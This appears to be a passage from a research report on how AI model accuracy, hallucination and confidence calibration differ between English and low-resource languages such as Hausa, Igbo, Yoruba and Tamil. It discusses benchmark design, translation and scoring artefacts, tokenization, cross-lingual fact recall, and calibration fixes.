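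Exact matching also works better for names and dates than for advice. OpenAI's IndQA tests longer answers with 2,278 questions on Indian culture and daily life in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The questions were written by 261 experts, including journalists and scholars. Each question comes with an expert's ideal answer and a list of weighted criteria for what a response should include or avoid. A language model checks the response against the list, and the score is the share of available points the response earns.

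Suppose a question about a festival dish has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. A response that meets the first two scores 80%, even if it also contains a false claim that no criterion mentions, such as a wrong soaking time for a poisonous root. Someone cooking the dish for the first time might not notice the error.

OpenAI reports that its models have improved considerably on IndQA over two years but still have much room to improve. It warns against using the results to compare languages, because each language has different questions. The company kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, so comparisons with other companies' models may be unfair to OpenAI.

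### Long answers and planted errors

A user who asks about a disease or a law usually gets several paragraphs, which may contain a false sentence among many true ones. Checking such answers by hand in dozens of languages would cost too much, so Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, trained a model to find the false parts. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for false or unsupported text from a language model.)

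Researchers machine-translated about 30,000 English passages containing planted errors into 30 languages and used the translations to train an error detector. They then had GPT-4 write two questions about each of 25,685 Wikipedia articles and collected answers from 11 small open models. The detector checked each answer against the article and flagged the tokens (words or pieces of words) that looked false.

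Any detector raises false alarms and misses errors, so the researchers corrected the count. Let $H$ be the number of tokens flagged and $N$ the total number of tokens. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged tokens that really are false, and recall, $R$, is the share of false tokens that the detector flags. The estimated hallucination rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{P \times H}{R \times N} \times 100\%$$

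If the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 0.6, about 600 of the flagged tokens are false. If its recall is 0.5, those 600 are half of all the false tokens, so about 1,200 of the 10,000 tokens are false, a rate of 12%.

Across the 30 languages, the researchers found no correlation between the rate and either of their measures of a language's resources. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. Models wrote longer answers in languages with more text, so a typical answer in those languages contained more false tokens in total.

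This finding is weakest for the languages that matter most for this report. The correction depends on knowing the detector's precision and recall in each language, and only Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish had human labels. For the other 25, the researchers relied on errors planted by GPT-4, which are easier to find because they resemble the detector's training material. In German, the detector's combined score for precision and recall was 89.5 on planted errors and 65.0 on the human labels. Rates based on the two kinds of labels correlated strongly in the five languages, but all five have plenty of text. If the detector's true recall in Sindhi were half the estimate, the Sindhi rate would double to nearly 12%.

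An assistant can also get a low error rate by saying little. Three safe sentences about a fever would score better than a full answer with one mistake. The study did not measure what the answers left out.

Thoresen and Smart (2026) used a similar method in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* and found the pattern that the larger study did not. In their dataset, MultiWikiQHalluA, the model must answer from a Wikipedia passage it is given. They generated false answers in 215 languages and trained detectors for 30, but have published results for only four. For the model that did best in Icelandic, out of five, the detector flagged something in 18% of its Icelandic answers and 1% of its English answers. For the smallest model, the figures were 60% and 7%.

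The two studies measure different things. Answering from a passage tests whether a model can read a language and stick to the text, not whether it knows facts about the world. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detector may raise more false alarms in smaller languages, and that models split Icelandic words into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to flag something. Neither study can show how much more often a model invents facts in a language with little text.

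Companies could also use a second model to screen answers before users see them. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested how well this might work in four South African languages: isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. The researchers planted errors in government texts by changing dates, names, numbers and places, and people confirmed that the versions matched across languages. Four models found up to 23.6% fewer of the errors in these languages than in English. Giving the models background knowledge reduced the difference by 59% on average.

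Someone who depends on an isiZulu answer about a pension deadline would therefore get less protection from an automatic checker than an English speaker would. But tests with planted errors measure only whether a model can spot a mistake, not how often an assistant makes that mistake.

### How translation and scoring distort the gap

Even with parallel items, a difference between languages can come from the test. MGSM, which developers use widely, is a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated into ten languages in 2022. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, tested on MGSM in the usual way, scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The 17.6-point gap looked suspicious because so much text exists in French.

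The program that read the answers was part of the cause. It treated a full stop as a decimal point, so when a model wrote "2.000", which is two thousand in French notation, the program recorded 2. Correcting this raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. In Bengali, the program failed to match Bengali numerals with Western ones. Fixing the way it read answers raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 45.2% to 86.4% with no change to the questions.

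The translations had errors too. One English problem asked how many girls are not in the girl scouts, and the German version left out the "not". Another said that every second glass costs less, but its translation said every additional glass does. With the questions corrected as well, GPT-5's French score reached 98.4%, against 99.6% in English, a difference of three questions.

The correction method may have removed some real difficulty along with the errors. The researchers looked for faulty items among those that most strong models failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated the process or reworded the English until models could solve them. If a model had failed because its Telugu was weak, simpler Telugu wording would have hidden that weakness. But the faulty number reading and the missing "not" were plainly artefacts.

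Some smaller models also had a gap between languages even after the corrections. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B scored 81.2% in Swahili, compared with 99.6% in English. Small models are cheap to run and can work offline, so they may be the ones that people with poor connections use.

Similar trouble can arise in factual tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to have a mother tongue effect of +24 points on MultiLoKo, four times that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the scoring program couldn't parse the format of its English answers. Hupkes and Bogoychev left the model out of their analysis of transfer between languages. Translation errors are also hard to avoid. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) used GPT-4 to translate TruthfulQA into eight languages. Native speakers judged 96.4% of the translations accurate, and the researchers repaired the rest. Uncorrected,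 the errors alone could have produced a gap of 3 or 4 points.

Translation by a language model can also make the gap between a model's scores in English and in another language look too small. Du and colleagues gave 25 models the same items from two tests in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. In one of the tests, Belebele, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a short passage.

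| Belebele in Tamil | Accuracy | Points below English |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 98.8% | – |
| Human translation | 83.5% | 15.3 |
| Language model's translation | 92.6% | 6.2 |

A developer using the machine translation would have measured well under half the loss found with the human translation. Models scored higher on the machine translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, but only 12 of the differences were large enough to rule out chance. The comparison used 100 items per test and language, and only one language model produced the machine translations.

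Du and colleagues think the likely reason is that a language model's translation stays close to the English, which makes it easier for other models to follow. If so, the 15.3-point loss is the more accurate figure. But mistakes by the human translators, like those in MGSM, would produce the same pattern by making some items impossible to answer. Testing Tamil speakers on both versions could show which explanation is right. If they did equally well on both, the human translation would be sound and the extra loss would be due to the models.

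Other studies got different results from machine translation. In MultiLoKo, using Google Translate lowered every model's average score, by up to 6 points, probably because some questions no longer made sense. Calvo Figueras and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate TruthfulQA and found no significant difference from the professional translation. The Basque average was 56.1 with Claude's translation and 55.1 with the professional one. About 100 of the 817 answers got a different mark, often because of a single synonym, but the changes in each direction roughly balanced.

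The effect of machine translation depends on the translator and the task. Test makers should at least state who or what translated each item, since an effect of 6 points and one of 15 could lead to different decisions about whether to offer an assistant in Tamil. People who write to an assistant in Tamil also use local words and make spelling mistakes, which neither translation reproduces.

### Questions with no written answer

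Most test makers take their correct answers from documents. MultiLoKo's questions come from popular Wikipedia pages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used only Wikipedia articles of at least 2,000 characters with a history of shared editing. Ko and colleagues told their annotators to record up to four links supporting each answer. These rules make the marking more reliable, but they limit the tests to questions whose answers somebody has already published.

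Many questions from sole-source users are about subjects that may have no good page. A mother in Kano may want to know whether a powder sold in the market is safe to give with a malaria drug. A farmer may ask which of two local names for a weed refers to the poisonous one. If no good page exists, the model is less reliable, the user can't check its answer, and the benchmark leaves the question out. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate accuracy for these users, and we can't use the benchmarks to measure by how much.

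IndQA partly avoids this problem because its experts wrote the ideal answers themselves. Pharmacists, midwives and farmers could do the same for a test for Kano. The work is slow, and OpenAI needed 261 people for one country. Experts also disagree, and their disagreements are harder to resolve where nothing is in print.

The choice of expert can change a score noticeably. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, studied a six-language test of finding personal details, such as names and phone numbers, in customer messages. They scored one annotator's labels against the official answers, then scored the same labels against an independent expert reviewer's answers. The score fell by 5 points overall and by 7.6 points in Hindi. One cause was that when two annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the process that made the official answers almost always kept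 the first annotator's version.

That task does not test facts, so the effect may be a different size in tests that do. But the annotators had the message in front of them and mostly disagreed about where a name or number began and ended, while two herbalists asked about a market remedy could disagree about whether it works.

Some questions have no known answer. If no one has ever tested the powder with the malaria drug, the best response is to say so and advise against combining them until someone who knows more can help. KoSimpleQA counts a claim that no record exists as an error if a record can be found. Here the claim would be true, so a fair test would give it full marks. But to write such an item, the test maker would have to establish that nobody knows the answer, which is harder than finding a link.

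## How large the accuracy gap is in current models, and what causes it

The best assistants now do well on translated exam questions in most of the languages that developers test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global MMLU and 93.0% on MILU, which tests knowledge relevant to India in English and ten Indian languages.

A Hausa speaker can learn little from an average over 42 languages. If a model scored 30 points lower in one language than in the other 41, the average would fall by only 0.7 points. Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that output quality varies by language, but gives only averages for these two tests.

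### Scores by language

The company had published a breakdown by language in February 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model one step below its best at the time. For the first time, the card compared scores in English with scores in individual low-resource languages. It covers three of Anthropic's own models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These are the percentages of Global MMLU questions that each model got right:

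| | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 92.5 |
| 12 low-resource languages | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Hausa | 78.8 | 84.1 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 88.8 |
| Yoruba | 73.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
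| Igbo | 77.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 88.1 |

The five models' averages were within about 3 points of their English scores in the high- and mid-resource language groups, and 5 to 12 points below them in the low-resource group. All five models now have successors.

Sonnet 4.6 scored 77% in Igbo, 16 points lower than in English. It got 23 in 100 questions wrong in Igbo, more than three times as many as the 7 in 100 it got wrong in English. An Igbo speaker would have to catch about 70% of the errors to act on as few wrong answers as an English speaker who catches none. Lucky guesses also hide part of the gap. If Sonnet 4.6 guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 91% of the answers in English and 69% in Igbo, a gap of 22 points.

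English scores were a poor guide to scores in other languages. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored almost the same in English, at 92.9% and 93.1%, but GPT-5.2 Pro was almost 9 points ahead in Igbo. A health charity that chose between them on their English results would have had about an even chance of picking the model that made far more mistakes in Igbo.

The comparison between companies isn't perfectly even, because each model ran with its own settings for "thinking", the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Anthropic also left out a small share of responses as invalid, and didn't report whether these were more common in some languages. Its own models did worse than its competitors' in the low-resource languages, so the figures don't seem flattering to Anthropic.

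A bigger worry is that some of the errors may come from garbled questions, because Global MMLU relies on machine translation for Igbo, Hausa, Chichewa, Shona and Somali, among other languages. Bad translation can't explain the whole gap, since professional translators handled the Yoruba questions and Yoruba was still the lowest-scoring language for three of the five models. Machine translation could even make the gap look smaller than it is, if models process machine-translated Igbo more accurately than the Igbo that people write, as Du and colleagues found for Tamil.

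The gaps on MILU were much smaller. The largest was about 5 points, and all five models did better in Hindi than in English. MILU's questions aren't matched across languages, so the Hindi ones may have been easier. But these languages also have far more text than Igbo, and some of the questions are about India, which gives English less of an advantage than a translated American exam does.

### Changes between model generations

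Progress since February has depended a good deal on which model a person uses. These are the overall averages for successive Claude models, in percent, with English included:

| Model | Global MMLU | MILU |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| Opus 5 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| Fable 5 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.0 | 93.0 |

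Between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, the share of wrong answers on Global MMLU fell from 9.9% to 6.0%. Over roughly the same period, the Sonnet models hardly improved. (The scores come from two system cards, and the testing methods may differ slightly, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.)

The larger models very probably improved in the low-resource languages too. Suppose Fable 5.1 averaged 96% in English and the 29 better-resourced languages, which is higher than any of the February models scored even in English. Its average in the 12 low-resource languages would then have to be 89%, compared with 85.5% for Opus 4.6. If it averaged 95% in the first group, it would have to average 91.5% in the second. On these assumptions, the gap between the two groups is now between 3 and 7 points, compared with 6.5 for Opus 4.6.

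The gap has halved at one end of that range and hasn't shrunk at the other, but the model would make fewer mistakes in Hausa in either case.

A model's score in one language can fall while its average across languages rises. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the score rose by 7 points in Yoruba and 5 in Hausa, fell by 1.2 in Igbo, and did not change in English and the high-resource languages. If Anthropic ran all of the roughly 14,000 questions, the drop in Igbo is probably not due to chance. A developer that watched only the average would have missed that Igbo speakers were getting slightly worse answers.

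Thinking made a larger difference than a change of generation. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global MMLU with thinking at maximum effort than with thinking off. All the Claude scores above for Sonnet 4.6 and later models are with thinking at maximum effort. Thinking takes time and computing power, so a cheap or free service may limit or omit it, and its users would then get worse answers than the published scores suggest.

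### The languages that remain worst, and those without a score

Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali, all African languages. The other Claude models also had their lowest or nearly their lowest scores in these five. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both scored lowest in Yoruba. Sonnet 4.6's score in Swahili, 87.0%, was higher than in most of the group, and its score in Nepali, 89.1%, was the best of the group.

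Together, Global MMLU and MILU cover 49 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. They leave out Urdu, Thai, Burmese, Pashto, Oromo and Fula, each of which has tens of millions of speakers. They also leave out Kanuri, which many families in north-eastern Nigeria speak at home, so neither test measures how accurately an assistant answers a parent who asks a question in Kanuri.

Models are probably less accurate on average in untested languages than in tested ones. Benchmarks get translated into languages that have professional translators, volunteers or a usable translation program available, and each of these is more likely for a language that already has plenty of text. Urdu and Thai are exceptions, since both have a lot of text online.

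In 2025 Google listed more than 140 supported languages for its open-weight Gemma 3 models and Alibaba listed 119 for Qwen3, but technical reports usually give scores for far fewer. GPT OSS 20B's Swahili results in mathematics suggest that small open-weight models may have larger accuracy gaps than most of those in the table.

### Too little text to learn from

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, comparing its prediction with the actual text, and adjusting itself slightly. Over trillions of repetitions, it picks up grammar, the meanings of words and many facts. The more often a fact appears, especially in different wordings, the more reliably the model learns it.

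If a fact about malaria appeared at the same rate in the English and Hausa files of CC-100, a model trained on them would see it once in Hausa for every 1,300 times in English. It would also see fewer examples of the Hausa words a parent might use to describe a fever than of their English equivalents. The model may therefore misinterpret a question in Hausa, or interpret it correctly but lack the fact needed to answer it.

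The February scores are surprisingly high given how little Hausa text there is. No model could have learned law, medicine and physics from Hausa web pages alone, so most of the knowledge it can use in Hausa must have come from text in other languages, mainly English. With the same correction for guessing as before, Sonnet 4.6 scored about 91% in English and 79% in Hausa. If it could also answer in English every question it could answer in Hausa without guessing, roughly 87% of its English knowledge was available to someone who asked in Hausa. In Igbo the figure was 76%.

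A shortage of text also can't explain why models differ so much. Every developer faces the same shortage of Igbo on the public web, yet the Igbo gap was 16 points for Sonnet 4.6, 8 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 6 for Gemini 3 Pro. Longer thinking doesn't seem to explain the differences either, because GPT-5.2 Pro had a smaller gap than Sonnet 4.6 but thought less. On a sample of English questions, it wrote a median of 127 tokens of thinking per question, compared with 246 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1,078 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer could therefore probably close more than half of Sonnet 4.6's Igbo gap, for example by collecting different text, cleaning it better or giving it more weight in training.

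Datology AI, a company that prepares training data for other developers, reached a similar conclusion from experiments in 13 languages. Researchers have long worried about a "curse of multilinguality", in which a model performs worse in each language because all of them share its limited capacity. Datology AI attributes many of the reported losses to the poor quality and mix of training data, which developers can correct, rather than to a basic limit on capacity. When it improved only the English text, scores on three tests rose in 12 of the 13 languages, by an average of 3.9% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 50% to about 52%.

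The company sells the remedy it recommends, and a two-point gain would close only a small part of the gap in Igbo. But the direction of the effect fits the Hausa scores. Better English text would not help in other languages if a model stored what it learned in each language separately.

### How tokenizers split words

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. Developers usually build the list of possible tokens from a large sample of text. They start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and find the two that most often appear side by side. They add that pair to the list as a new token and repeat the process, often more than 100,000 times. If most of the sample is English, "th" becomes a token early on, then "the", and eventually whole words such as "medicine". A Yoruba word that rarely occurs in the sample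 doesn't get its own token, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments.

Some writing systems are at a disadvantage because their characters take more bytes. The plain letter "o" takes one byte, while the Yoruba letter "ọ́", with a dot below and a high-tone mark, takes five. Every character in the Amharic script takes three, so the three-character greeting ሰላም ("peace") takes nine, and a tokenizer with no Amharic in its vocabulary would split it into nine pieces.

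Text costs more when it is split into more tokens, because developers charge by the token. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a 500-token answer costs 2 cents. If the same answer takes three times as many tokens in another language, it costs 6 cents and takes about three times as long to write. A charity that pays for an assistant could then afford only a third as many answers.

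Fragments may also make a language harder to learn. Unlike a token for "medicine", a two-letter fragment occurs in hundreds of unrelated words, so the model has to work out the meaning from the combination of fragments. Many people also leave out the marks when they type Yoruba, and without them "oko" can mean a farm, a husband, a hoe or a vehicle. Leaving them out also changes the tokens, so what the model learned from marked text is less useful for reading an ordinary message.

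The February scores suggest that tokenizers are not the main cause of the gap, at least for large models on exam questions. The seven lowest-scoring languages for Sonnet 4.6 all use the Latin alphabet, but if tokenizers were the main cause, languages with their own scripts should do worst. Of the other five languages in the low-resource group, only Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, while Amharic, Kyrgyz, Sinhala and Nepali use other scripts. All five models also did better in Amharic than in Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet.

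Script could still matter for facts about particular people and places. English and Hausa articles both write the name of the city as "Kano", so a model can easily connect what it learns about that name in one language with the other. Amharic writes it as ካኖ, which has no bytes in common with "Kano", so the model has to learn separately that the two names are the same. An exam question about cell division doesn't depend on such names, which may be one reason models do fairly well in Amharic on Global MMLU.

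### Facts that a model recalls in only one language

Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on the language of the question, because it doesn't keep its facts in a list that it can look up from any language. If a model learns from an English article that a certain bridge opened in 1932, an English question about the bridge produces internal activity similar to what the article produced, and the model gives the right date. The same question in Yoruba produces somewhat different activity. The model still gives the right date if that activity is close enough to the English activity, but otherwise it may give a wrong one.

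ECLeKTic, a test from researchers at Google, measures this failure. The researchers looked for subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, wrote questions based on those articles, and translated each question into the other 11 languages. A model that has learned the fact most likely learned it in the article's language, so to answer in any other language it has to use a fact it learned in a different one.

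In results from June 2026, models scored 38.4% on average when researchers asked questions in the ordinary way, in the question's own language, and 50% or more when researchers had them reason through several languages before answering. That is at least 11 more right answers per 100 questions. Reasoning doesn't supply a model with new documents, so most of those additional answers must have rested on facts that the model already had but would otherwise have failed to produce. Some of the gain may have come from longer reasoning, regardless of language.

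In MultiLoKo, too, models often produced a fact in one language and missed it in another.

### Telling missing facts from facts the model fails to recall

A parent who gets a wrong answer in Yoruba can't tell whether the model has the right one somewhere. The distinction matters to the developer, because the two failures need different repairs. Suppose that a model has a share $K$ of the facts needed for a set of questions and can produce all of them in English. In Yoruba it produces a share $r$ of those facts. Ignoring lucky guesses and facts that it has only in Yoruba,

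$$\text{accuracy in English} = K, \qquad \text{accuracy in Yoruba} = K \times r, \qquad \text{gap} = K\,(1-r)$$

For questions about common medicines, $K$ might be 0.9 and $r$ might be 0.8. The model then gets 90% right in English and 72% in Yoruba, a gap of 18 points. For questions about herbs sold in one market, $K$ might be only 0.2. With the same $r$, the model gets 20% right in English and 16% in Yoruba, so the gap is 4 points.

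The accuracy gap between English and other languages is smallest where the answers are worst. A developer that prioritized the largest gaps would work on questions about medicines first and might never get to questions about herbs. For local questions, accuracy itself is more informative than the gap with English.

A tester can separate the two failures in a few steps. The first is to ask the same question in English. If the model gets it right, the fact is there and the trouble lies in understanding the Yoruba question or recalling the fact. If the model is wrong in both languages, the tester can add a document that contains the answer and ask again in Yoruba. A right answer now suggests that the fact was missing. Another wrong answer suggests that the model can't read the document or the question well enough. (A few facts will escape this procedure because the model learned them only in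 some third language, such as French.)

Reasoning in several languages can help a model recall a fact it has learned, as the ECLeKTic results show, but it can't supply one the model never learned. It also makes each answer slower and more expensive, which is a drawback for the people with the worst connections and the least money. Reasoning in English can also bring in facts from the wrong country. Someone in Kano who asks which number to call in an emergency needs 112, but a model that reasons in English might well answer 911.

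Retrieval, in which the assistant looks up documents before it answers, can supply facts that the model lacks. Anthropic gave its models no tools in the Global MMLU and MILU tests, so an assistant with a search engine might score higher than the results above. Retrieval suits national treatment guidelines, which are written down and change too often for a model's memory to be reliable. But the model still has to choose the right document, read it and write the answer in Yoruba. The models that Thoresen and Smart tested produced more suspect text in Icelandic than in English, even when given the right passage.

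More training text could help with both failures, depending on what it contains. A developer can machine-translate English textbooks into Igbo, which gives the model practice in Igbo and may strengthen the link between the two languages. But the translations won't add any facts about Igbo towns, crops or remedies. For those, the developer has to find text that Igbo speakers wrote about their own lives, or pay people to write it. Radio archives, agricultural leaflets and clinic handouts would be obvious sources, though much of that material has probably never been online.

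## Whether confidence tracks accuracy across languages, and whether users can tell

An assistant that makes more mistakes in Tamil than in English does less harm if it is also less confident in Tamil. It can then withhold or flag the answers it doubts, so a user who can't check them independently gets fewer answers but not more false ones.

Suppose an assistant answers only when its confidence is at least 90%. Out of 100 English questions, it is 95% confident on 80 and would get 76 of them right. On the other 20 it is 50% confident and would get 10 right. In a second language it would get 77 of the 100 right instead of 86, and what the user sees depends on what happens to its confidence:

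| | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 4 |
| Second language, confidence falls with accuracy | 60 | 3 |
| Second language, confidence stays the same | 80 | 12 |

An accuracy benchmark would give the model the same score in the last two rows, but a user who catches no errors would act on 3 wrong answers in one and 12 in the other.

### A threshold that fails outside English

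Du and colleagues measured how closely confidence tracks accuracy in 25 decision models, which are language models that pick from a list of options and give each option a probability. Such a model might identify the command requested in a message, or judge whether a message is harmful, and other software then acts on the probability without human review. The 25 models were among the top 27 open-weight entries on a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. They answered 25,626 parallel items in 14 languages, on tasks ranging from exam questions to detecting toxic text.

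Every model was less accurate in each of the other 13 languages than in English. The average loss was 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. These are the results for some of the languages, in points relative to English except in the last column:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Added overconfidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
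| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | 92.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

(The differences of 0.1 are due to rounding.) In English, average confidence was only 0.4 points above accuracy, so most of the overconfidence appeared when the language changed.

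The last column shows how much harm two or three points of overconfidence can do. For each model, the researchers found the lowest confidence threshold at which its accepted English answers were 95% accurate, then applied that threshold to the other languages. In Tamil, only 90% of the accepted answers were correct, so the error rate was double that in English.

Out of 1,000 English questions, a typical model would answer about 850 and get 42 or 43 of those wrong. With the same threshold in Tamil, it would answer about 800 and get 80 wrong. A developer could raise the threshold until the Tamil answers were 95% accurate, as in English, but the model would then answer only about 600 questions, with 30 wrong. It would withhold 200 more answers, of which 50 would be wrong and 150 right. Whether this is better for users depends on where else they can get answers.

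The repair loses so many right answers because confidence also becomes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50 is no better than a coin toss. The average AUROC was 89.5 on the English versions of the Tamil items and 85.3 on the Tamil versions.

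The results also differed widely between tasks. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3, and in Tamil overconfidence on these questions rose by 8.4 points. A parent asking which drug treats malaria is asking a knowledge question, so the overall average probably understates the problem for them.

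### Repairing the threshold

To set a threshold for Tamil, a developer needs Tamil questions with known answers. Du and colleagues set thresholds using 50, 200 and 500 such questions and tested each threshold on the remaining questions. The accepted Tamil answers were 93.4%, 94.5% and 94.8% accurate, compared with 90.0% under the English threshold. Using just 50 questions cut the error rate among accepted answers by about a third, and going from 200 to 500 made little difference.

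Those figures are averages over 200 random draws, and a developer with 50 questions gets only one draw. If the model accepts 30 of the 50 and gets 5% of those wrong, the threshold depends on one or two errors. A second set of 50 questions could easily give a different threshold.

The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by dividing its raw scores by a single number. Fitting that number with 500 labelled items per language lowered expected calibration error outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%. Fitting it on English alone overcorrected, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident on average in the other languages. Like the threshold, the number needs to be fitted on data from the language in which it will be used, such as Tamil.

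A developer can also start with a better model. Eight of the 25 were built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and they lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil. The other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7 points. Qwen3.8 already had this weakness before anyone tuned it for decisions, and the untuned version lost 21.4 points, compared with 3.9 for Google's untuned Gemma 4. Overconfidence in Tamil also rose by 5.3 points for the Qwen3.8 models, compared with 1.5 for the Gemma 4 models. An English ranking doesn't show these differences. The model that ranked 17th on the leaderboard had the best accuracy and calibration across the 14 languages, and it was hardly more overconfident in other languages than in English.

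Training can improve calibration more than accuracy, but this depends on the type of training. When Du and colleagues tuned Gemma 4 themselves, its accuracy loss outside English hardly changed, but its added overconfidence fell from 3.0 points to between 1.1 and 2.1. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions made them overconfident in low-resource languages that were not in the training data, without making them more accurate. It recommends label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct answer a probability somewhat below 100%. But when Du and colleagues tried label smoothing on Gemma 4, the added overconfidence rose from 1.1 to 1.8 points, so it is not a reliable fix.

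Multiple-choice answers are much easier to score than a three-paragraph answer about a fever, and a threshold that works for one may not work for the other. Each test also had at most 100 items per language. Language models had translated a fifth of the non-English items, which tends to make the losses look smaller. On human translations alone, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and confidence by 2.2.

### Other models and open-ended answers

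General-purpose chat models are also worse calibrated outside English, but the error doesn't always go in the same direction. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of open models on exam questions in 15 languages and reading questions in 122. On the exam questions, Meta's LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages.

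LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English. Across all the languages in one exam set, its average confidence was 36% and its accuracy was 43%. Aya, which Cohere designed for many languages, had an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%. If each model withheld answers below a fixed confidence threshold, LLaMA3 users would miss many correct answers. Aya users would receive many wrong ones, which is a much greater risk for people with no other source.

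LLaMA3's calibration error in Yoruba was 8.2%, the lowest of any language except English. But it got only 27% of the four-option questions right, barely better than guessing, and its confidence was a weak guide to which answers were correct (AUROC 58, where 50 is chance). The model seemed well calibrated because it had low confidence in nearly all its answers, and most of them were wrong.

The gap was just as clear when LLaMA3 wrote its own answers to factual questions. Its calibration error, averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in the other languages. Training on more languages seems to help. Qwen2.5, trained on text in 29 languages, had a calibration error 5.5 points higher outside English, while the difference for Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, was 1.6 points. All of these models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and are well behind today's best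 assistants, which may be better calibrated.

The confidence of still smaller models may be of little use for factual questions. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, studied systems in which a small model passes the questions it is unsure about to a larger one. They tested small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, low confidence was no better than chance at identifying the errors that the larger model could correct, because the small models were often confident and wrong.

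Ranking all the questions together by confidence also made the share sent to the larger model differ by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Giving each language the same quota removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy. Without equal quotas, a company that uses such a system to save money could unknowingly give speakers of one language much less access to its better model.

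### Doubt that never reaches the answer

A model's internal activity may contain signs of uncertainty that its answers don't express. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues asked four open models for facts, such as the capital of a county, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether each answer would be wrong, using the model's internal activity as it began to answer.

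On the questions about capitals, average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali, but the classifier's AUROC fell only from 79 to about 74. The classifier could still tell many of the wrong Bengali answers from the right ones.

Percentage changes in accuracy and AUROC are not quite comparable, because an AUROC of 50 already means chance. Measured from 50, the classifier lost about a fifth of its power on the Bengali capitals, which is still far less than the models lost. On the science exam questions in Bengali, the models and the classifier each lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The signal seems to hold up much better for simple facts than for harder questions.

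Part of the signal may also come from how the answers were marked. A program counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. In a manual check, this marking was right in about 88% of cases outside English, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct names with unusual spellings.

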